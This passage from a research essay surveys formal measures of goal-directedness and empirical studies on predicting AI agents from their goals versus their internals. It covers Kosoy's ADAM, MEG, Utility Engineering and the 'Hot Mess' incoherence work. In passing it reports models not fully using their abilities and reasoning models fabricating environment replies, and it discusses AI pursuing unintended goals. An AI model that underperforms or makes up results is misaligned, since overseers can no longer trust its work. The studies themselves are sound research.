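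The measure also gives a *g* of about zero to contrived goals like the twitching robot's, because such a goal has to contain the whole policy and is therefore about as complex as the policy. One commenter objected that any shortening of the goal would shorten the policy equally, so the policy could never be much more complex than the goal. Kosoy agreed that this was true of the contrived goal, but replied that some policies also have another goal that is far simpler than the policy itself. Only those policies get a high *g*.

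A high *g* puts the same lower limit on the resources needed to predict an agent from its goal or by copying its policy, so it doesn't show which method needs fewer. Each method must need at least *g* more than the goal and prior do. If a forecaster could work out the best action from the goal with fewer resources, that method would itself be a policy that did at least as well as the agent, and the agent's *g* would be lower. The limit also applies to copying, because the agent's own policy is one of those that do at least as well as it does. A forecaster without the resources for either method can still expect the agent to do well, much as an observer does in Vingean agency.

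Kosoy's measure penalizes a policy's computation once, however long the policy runs, whereas the four-action example penalized forecasters for their computation at every step. If the example applied the penalty only once, the penalty would become negligible over a long enough run, and the program would score better than the goal for any agent that ever made a mistake. The long-run threshold of 2.4 percent therefore exists only because the example penalized computation at every step.

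### A price at which agents might change in kind

Kosoy calls a policy "perfectly goal-directed" if its *g* is infinite, which means that no machine with finite memory can do as well. The standard prior gives less weight to environments that take more computation, and whether a policy qualifies can depend on the size of this penalty. She thinks that a policy that qualifies at one penalty also qualifies at any larger one. If the prior penalizes only one resource, each such policy then has a *minimal price*, the smallest penalty at which it qualifies. A policy with a lower minimal price is more intelligent in this sense, because it remains perfectly goal-directed even when computation is penalized less.

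In Kosoy's standard prior, the probability of an environment falls exponentially with its cost, much as the probability that a gas molecule is in a given state falls exponentially with the state's energy (the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution). The rate of the fall in the gas depends on the temperature, and prices play a similar role in the prior. Kosoy therefore suggests that the minimal price might be the point of a phase transition, like the temperature at which water freezes.

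This is the most promising suggestion so far for a threshold that nobody sets by convention, but Kosoy introduces it with "perhaps" and doesn't prove that such a transition exists. It also doesn't apply to any system that anyone could build. A real AI system runs on a machine with finite memory, and that machine does exactly as well as the system does, so the system's *g* can't exceed the cost of its own policy. Its *g* is therefore always finite, which means the system has no minimal price. At best, the phase transition would be a fact about ideal agents, and someone would still have to show that real systems behave similarly as they approach the ideal.

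Several other parts of the theory are conjectures. One is that a random process would, on average, produce policies whose *g* is not much higher than the complexity of the process, so intelligence is unlikely to arise by chance. Another, more relevant to forecasting, concerns a policy that has a high *g* under two different combinations of goal and prior. Kosoy conjectured that above some level of *g*, the best policy for one combination would also be nearly optimal for the other, so an observer could choose either without much error. This would make goals much easier to identify in highly intelligent agents. She later said that her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, although another version might work. Even in the original statement, the required level of *g* could differ between goals.

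Kosoy's later version, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), is called the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. It defines

*g*(π) = max [min *K*(π′) − *K*(*U*, *M*)],

where the minimum is over all policies that do at least as well as π, and the maximum is over utility functions *U* and programming languages *M*. The choice of language determines the agent's prior, because the prior favours environments that are simple to program in that language. *K* is the length of the shortest program, so computing is free.

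Kosoy first thought that a measure like this had to penalise computation, for much the same reason that not penalising planning weakens Orseau and colleagues' comparison. "Do whatever is best for *U* given ζ" is a short program, so it seemed that no policy could be much more complex than its goal. She then realised that this argument fails if the prior covers every environment that a computer could simulate, because no program can compute the best policy for that prior.

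Kosoy interprets ADAM as roughly "how many of the bits needed to describe" a policy contribute to its agency. A policy's score can't be much higher than the length of its shortest program. For a machine with *n* internal states, the score can't grow faster than *n* log *n*, so a thermostat with a handful of states can't score highly. An open question is how closely spaced the possible scores are. Kosoy asks for a function *f*, growing as slowly as possible, such that for every *n* some policy scores between *n* and *f*(*n*). Any large gaps between scores would be natural places to look for a threshold, but without them the scale itself provides no such place.

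*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also proposes a new conjecture about identifying goals. The conjecture is that if an ideal agent's policy is the best one for two utility functions, then near any possible history each function is a rescaled version of the other. According to a note added later, this is false as stated, but other versions might be true.

ADAM does not penalize computing, so its scores don't depend on how fast anyone's computer is. This could give a defender of the capability threshold a scale that is the same for all predictors. However, Kosoy lists limited computing among the main problems her theory still has to solve, and expects to replace ADAM's prior and complexity measure with ones that take it into account. The new scores would then have to give computing some weight.

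### Which axis the threshold is on

None of these calculations gives a threshold in capability alone. In the four-action example, each forecaster has a definite threshold in the agent's error rate, but that rate measures only how close the agent is to optimal for one goal, so a noughts-and-crosses program could pass it easily. Kosoy's minimal price is a threshold in the price of computing.

A defender would also need a scale of capability that doesn't depend on arbitrary choices. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring a policy by its expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that the choice of programming language used to define "simple" can change this score, with no useful limit on how much. ADAM is less arbitrary because changing the language shifts its scores by at most a constant. But ADAM measures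 how much harder a goal is to achieve than to state, so we can't tell from its scores whether forecasting from goals or from mechanism takes fewer resources.

We can still plot the agent's reliability on one axis and the extra compute penalty for simulating it, compared with planning, on the other. The crossover is then a line rather than a point. A capability threshold would be a good approximation if this line were nearly parallel to the penalty axis, because all forecasters would then find the crossover at about the same reliability. In the four-action example, however, the crossover reliability varies widely with the penalty. If simulation is penalized no more than planning, the goal does better than the program in the long run only if the agent never errs, but if simulation is penalized over 2 bits more per step, the goal does better however often the agent errs.

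Forecasters who rent computers in the same market can still face different prices in bits, because the market sets the price of computing in dollars, and converting it into bits requires knowing how much each forecaster would pay for a more accurate prediction. Suppose that simulating the agent costs a tenth of a cent more per step than planning. If avoiding one bit of error is worth half a cent to one forecaster, the extra cost equals 0.2 bits, and predicting from the goal is better in the long run when the agent errs in fewer than 2.4 percent of its steps. If it is worth only a quarter of a cent to another, the extra cost equals 0.4 bits, and the threshold rises to 5.6 percent. For an agent that errs in 4 percent of its steps, simulation is therefore better for the first forecaster and the goal is better for the second, even if they own the same computer and ask the same question.

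## Whether objectives predict AI systems better as capability grows

The example of the agent with four actions assumed an error rate. With real AI systems, researchers have to measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, then compare weaker systems with stronger ones to see whether the fit improves steadily, jumps or gets worse. In chess, human moves matched Stockfish's more often as the players' skill increased, and the rise was fairly smooth, but the players' goal was clear. To predict a language model from its goal, a forecaster has to know what the goal is, whether the model will use its abilities to pursue it, what the model believes, and what kinds of mistakes it makes. Researchers have mostly studied these separately.

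### Scoring a goal by its predictions

The mouse's scores came from the measure closest to this question, which MacDermott and colleagues call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how well we can predict a system by assuming that it optimises a given utility function.

As with the mouse, they use models that reach different levels of success and are otherwise as random as possible. In a world where the agent acts step by step, each of these models chooses action *a* in state *s* with a probability proportional to

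exp(β *Q*(*s*, *a*)),

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is roughly the utility the model can expect after taking that action. The number β is how consistently the model pursues the goal. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. MEG uses the β that predicts the system best, and adds up how much better its predictions are than random guesses:

MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(*a* | *s*) + ln *k*)],

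where π_β is the model's probability for the action the system took, *k* is the number of available actions, and the sum is over the system's choices. The score is 0 for a system that acts at random or can't affect the goal. It reaches its maximum, ln *k* per choice, when the system always takes the only best action.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in 2024 in a grid world of 4 by 10 squares. The agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They made the agent less capable by having it act at random in some fraction of its steps. They also had a neural network search for whatever reward made the agent most predictable. (The first row of the table comes from a companion experiment in the same world.)

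| Steps taken at random | MEG for the world's actual reward | MEG for the best reward the search found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores rise as the agent improves, but the first column appears to jump just before perfection and the second doesn't. Both columns score the same agents, so the difference probably comes from how MEG models mistakes. Its models make a mistake less often the more reward it loses, whereas these agents stepped off the cliff as readily as they made any other error. To match an agent that keeps falling off the cliff, the model needs a low β, which makes it predict careless behaviour everywhere. A reward with a smaller penalty for the cliff would avoid this problem. Predictions can therefore be poor even when we know the goal exactly, if we are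 wrong about how the agent fails.

MEG compares the goal only with chance, and it has other limits as a test of the capability threshold. Its scores depend on the task. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to three, a perfect agent's score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more ways of behaving now earned a high reward. A language model that always gave the same answer would get the highest possible score with respect to its own text, since some utility function favours exactly that text. Calculating MEG also requires running many policies in the system's environment, which MacDermott and colleagues warn may be intractable for large systems.

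In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried a related idea on a language model. They ask whether a policy looks more like the result of optimising a randomly chosen reward or like a policy chosen in a less goal-directed way. Rewards that are zero nearly everywhere count as the most goal-directed case, because an agent has to look far ahead to earn them. As an analogy, they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, training some versions on every token (a word or part of a word) of the solutions, others on ten random tokens, and others on only one. A classifier using the models' internal activations ordered the three kinds correctly, even on a different set of maths problems. But this only shows that the activations contain traces of how a model was trained. Learning from one random token isn't obviously the same as having a distant goal, and Xu and Rivera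 didn't use the classifier to forecast behaviour or compare models of different capability.

### Preferences in larger models

The clearest evidence of steady improvement comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They drew pairs from a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made 23 language models choose one outcome from each pair. They then looked for utilities that would account for each model's choices.

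They treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that the model sometimes makes different choices between the same two outcomes. The probability that it prefers *x* to *y* is then

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* is one unit better on average and both standard deviations are 1, for example, the model should choose *x* about 76 percent of the time.

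The fitted utilities predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fitting, and their accuracy rose steadily with model size. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random would make a quarter of all sets of three outcomes circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1 percent were. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

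Larger models also had more similar utilities, probably because they had learned from much of the same text. A forecaster who had measured one large model's utilities could therefore make a reasonable guess about those of another they had never seen.

Critics have questioned what the choices measure. The answers of some models, including GPT-4o mini, depend heavily on which option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and average the answers, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. They point out that indifferent people also have to pick something. This is a fair defence of the averaging, but it doesn't explain why the fit improves. A small model might have preferences about the outcomes that don't show because the layout of the question affects its answers too much. Some of the improvement could then come from larger models reading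 questions better rather than having better-organised preferences.

The questions are also mostly about what a model says it prefers. Even choosing a painting to save doesn't require the model to act over many steps. The fitted "goal" is also much longer than the goal of winning at chess, since it has a mean and a standard deviation for each of 500 outcomes, or 1,000 numbers. It can predict how a model will rank two of those outcomes, but not what the model would do to bring one about.

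### Whether models use the abilities they have

A forecaster who knows a system's goal usually assumes that the system will try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested this assumption separately from capability. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

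Suppose two blocks picked at random make a tower 15 cm high on average, and a model using all its skill would build one 18 cm high. If the model builds a 17 cm tower, it scores 2/3, because it gains 2 cm over the random average out of a possible 3 cm. A less skilled model would score 1 if it used all the skill it had.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on each part of a task separately, to estimate how well they would do the full task if they fully used their abilities. In one part, the model had to find the height of a block and could measure it as often as it liked. Each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent, and averaging four measurements would halve that error. In the full task, the model had to find the two tallest of three to five blocks and stack them.

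Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in building a tower than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took none and built a worse tower than it could have. A forecaster who knew the model's goal and how well it could measure would have predicted a better tower.

The goal-directedness scores weren't closely related to capability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a particular arrangement when that was all they had to do, but were no better than other models when they also had to work out which arrangement to build. The two most goal-directed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to using all their abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, so a forecaster could learn how fully a particular model uses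 its abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but didn't close the gap between what it could do and what it did.

A model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that its developers may have trained it to give short answers, so it may have been trading accuracy for brevity. Both goals together might predict it well. The sample is also too small to establish a trend with capability. It leaves out reasoning models, whose developers have worked hardest on long tasks, because they kept making up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

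### Whether the remaining mistakes have a pattern

Even the best models make mistakes, and some mistakes are easier to predict than others. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One system always answers 13. Another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both have the same average squared error, but anyone who has watched the first system for a while can predict its next answer exactly.

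Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these two kinds of error with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a system's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "incoherence". The system that always answers 13 has an incoherence of 0, and the other has an incoherence of 1. They were testing an idea from the blog post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, which challenged the assumption that a superintelligent AI would pursue one goal with perfect consistency, on the grounds that people are intelligent but inconsistent.

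Hägele and colleagues ran several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, at least 30 times on each question. The questions covered science, general knowledge, software repairs and safety. The more a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. The same was true between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though their accuracy was similar.

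The effect of a model's size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on all kinds of question. Their incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

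Incoherence can rise with capability even when goals predict the more capable models better, because it measures variance as a share of total error. If a small model has a total error of 0.40, of which 0.16 is variance, and a large one has a total error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance, incoherence doubles from 40 to 80 percent. But the large model's answers are closer to the right one and their variance is half as large, so "it will give the right answer" is a better forecast for the large model.

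*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, makes a similar point. By this definition, a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias is highly incoherent, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. In the comments on the post, one of the paper's co-authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, which was whether a model's errors are consistent across repeated attempts. Another apologised for, and revised, the blog post that summarised the paper, but defended the findings. He argued that everyone expects models to get better at their tasks, and that the paper is about what the remaining failures will look like. He thinks an AI that pursues an unintended goal is less dangerous if it doesn't pursue the same one each time.

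*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that longer reasoning correlates with more varied answers, but doubts that this reveals anything about the models. For many questions, a short argument may make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long one can do so for any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. The correlation is still useful for forecasting, since a long chain of reasoning suggests that the answer could vary.

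The variance affects the crossover, though neither side discusses this. Hägele and colleagues measured differences between runs of the same model on the same question. Neither a goal nor a copy of the model run with different random numbers predicts these differences. The copy's advantage is that it reproduces systematic errors, which a forecast from the intended goal misses. If variance makes up more of the error in capable models, the copy loses some of that advantage, as the program did in the four-action example when the agent's mistakes were truly random.

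This assumes that nobody reduces the variance. Hägele and colleagues showed that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduces it by a factor roughly proportional to the number of answers. An agent that checks its own work might get a similar benefit. But an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average that action with others.

### What competence reveals about beliefs

The intentional stance also requires a forecaster to know what a system believes. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, working out those beliefs gets easier as agents become more capable.

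Their agent accepts any goal from a large set and tries to achieve it. A goal can have up to *n* stages, which the agent must complete in order. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Write *P* for the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show that an observer who sees only how the agent responds to different goals can estimate every such probability with an error of at most

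√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals that can't both succeed. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. We tell a robot either to open the door at least six times in ten pulls or to open it at most five times, and to signal which it will attempt. A competent robot picks the goal that is more likely to succeed. We can then change the numbers until it switches goals, and the switching point reveals how reliable the lever is.

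For an outcome that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.24 when the goals have up to 11 stages, 0.07 with 101 and 0.02 with 1,001. Greater reliability also lowers the bound. At 101 stages, reducing δ from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers it from 0.22 to 0.07. The bound falls gradually with both the number of stages and reliability. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action may reveal nothing, even if it achieves that result perfectly.

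An experiment tested a version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. As the agent learned to handle longer goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly as the formula suggests. This happened even though the agent always failed at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem.

The result supports part of the argument for predicting capable agents from their goals. If an agent's behaviour has to reflect how the world works, a forecaster who also knows this, like Bob in Demski's account of Vingean agency, mostly doesn't need to work out what the agent believes. This works less well for rare events. For an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000, the error bound at 101 stages is nearly five times that probability, so the agent may be badly wrong about it.

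But like the earlier proof by Richens and Everitt, the theorem takes the goal as given, so it can't help with a system like the CoinRun agent. It also assumes a finite, unchanging world that the agent can see completely. The observer recovers a model of the world, and predicting the agent's next action from that model would still require working out a good plan and guessing which of several good plans the agent will choose.

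### How the measure can create a jump

None of these studies found a sudden jump with capability, but the choice of measure can make steady progress look like one. Take the agent with four actions again, and suppose that it has a task of 40 steps. Someone who knows its goal predicts that it will take the best action every time. If its mistakes are independent of each other, two ways of scoring the forecast give these results:

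| Steps on which the agent takes the best action | Chance that the forecast is right about all 40 steps | Bits needed to correct the forecast, per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 0.63 |
| 95% | 13% | 0.37 |
| 98% | 45% | 0.17 |
| 99% | 67% | 0.10 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 0.01 |

In the middle column, the goal is almost useless until the agent gets about nine steps in ten right, and then quickly becomes reliable. In the last column, the same agent's corrections shrink by a modest amount each time. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many of the sudden jumps in ability reported as models grew larger came from scores that gave no credit for partly correct answers.

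The change from 1.5 to 67 percent is real and important to someone who needs all 40 steps to go right, because partial credit is no use to them. But it doesn't give us a capability threshold, because the share of steps the agent must get right before the forecast is more likely than not to be right depends on the length of the task. That share is 93.3 percent for a task with 10 steps, 98.3 percent for 40 steps, and 99.8 percent for 400.

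A smooth score can also hide a sudden change. If a model abruptly learned one task out of 100, its average score would rise by only one percentage point. The steady trends in Mazeika and colleagues' results are averages over many pairs of outcomes, so they don't rule out sudden changes in particular preferences.

### Goals and internals on the same task

All of these results could hold even if goals never predicted a system better than its mechanism, because the studies compare goals with chance, perfect performance or the truth. Two studies come closer to comparing goals with mechanism.

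Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to estimate the utility of an outcome from a model's activations. In small models, the probes predicted choices less well than utilities fitted directly to the choices, and the gap narrowed as the models got larger. But this compares two versions of a goal model, because the probes estimate the same utilities from activations and don't trace how a model arrives at its answer.

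*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* comes nearest. Its researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, walk through grids of different sizes to a goal square, with the whole grid in view. They checked how often each move was on a best route. They also trained a probe to read from the model's activations where the model seemed to think it was, and where it placed the goal and the walls. They could then ask how often a move was best on *that* map:

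| Grid | Moves that were best on the real map | Moves that were best on the map from the activations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% |

On small grids, the goal and the real map predicted the model's moves better than the goal and the model's apparent beliefs, a map that a probe read from its activations. On large grids, they did equally well. The researchers think the probe's maps were too blurred to represent the model's beliefs accurately. Still, more than half of the moves that were mistakes on the real map were correct on the probe's map. Information about the model's internals may therefore help most in predicting its errors, which the goal alone predicts worst. Some of the mistaken moves may have matched the probe's map by luck, since a map that puts the goal in the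 wrong place will make some bad moves look good.

The same researchers trained another network to predict the model's next moves directly from its activations, without assuming any goal. It predicted the first move correctly 66 percent of the time after the model had finished reasoning, and 42 percent of the time before. These lower figures aren't comparable with those in the table, which counts any best move as a success. If the goal is up and to the right in an open grid, both moves are best, so a forecaster who had to name one would be right only about half the time. Reading activations is also a much weaker way to use the mechanism than running a copy of the model, which AISI's replays showed can be very informative.

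The grids varied in difficulty, but the study tested only one model, so even this study can't show what happens as capability grows. None of the studies described here compares a goal model with a mechanistic one on the same forecasts across several levels of capability. The newest models they tested date from 2025 and are well behind the agents of late 2026. A direct test could use a family of models of different sizes on the same tasks. One forecaster would get only the goal and the situation, and another would get the weights and a fixed computing budget. Before the model acted, both would give probabilities for its next action and the final result. The researchers would score these forecasts in bits and record how much computing each forecaster used. Repeating the test with several budgets would show whether the model size at which the goal-based forecasts become more accurate depends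 on the computing budget.
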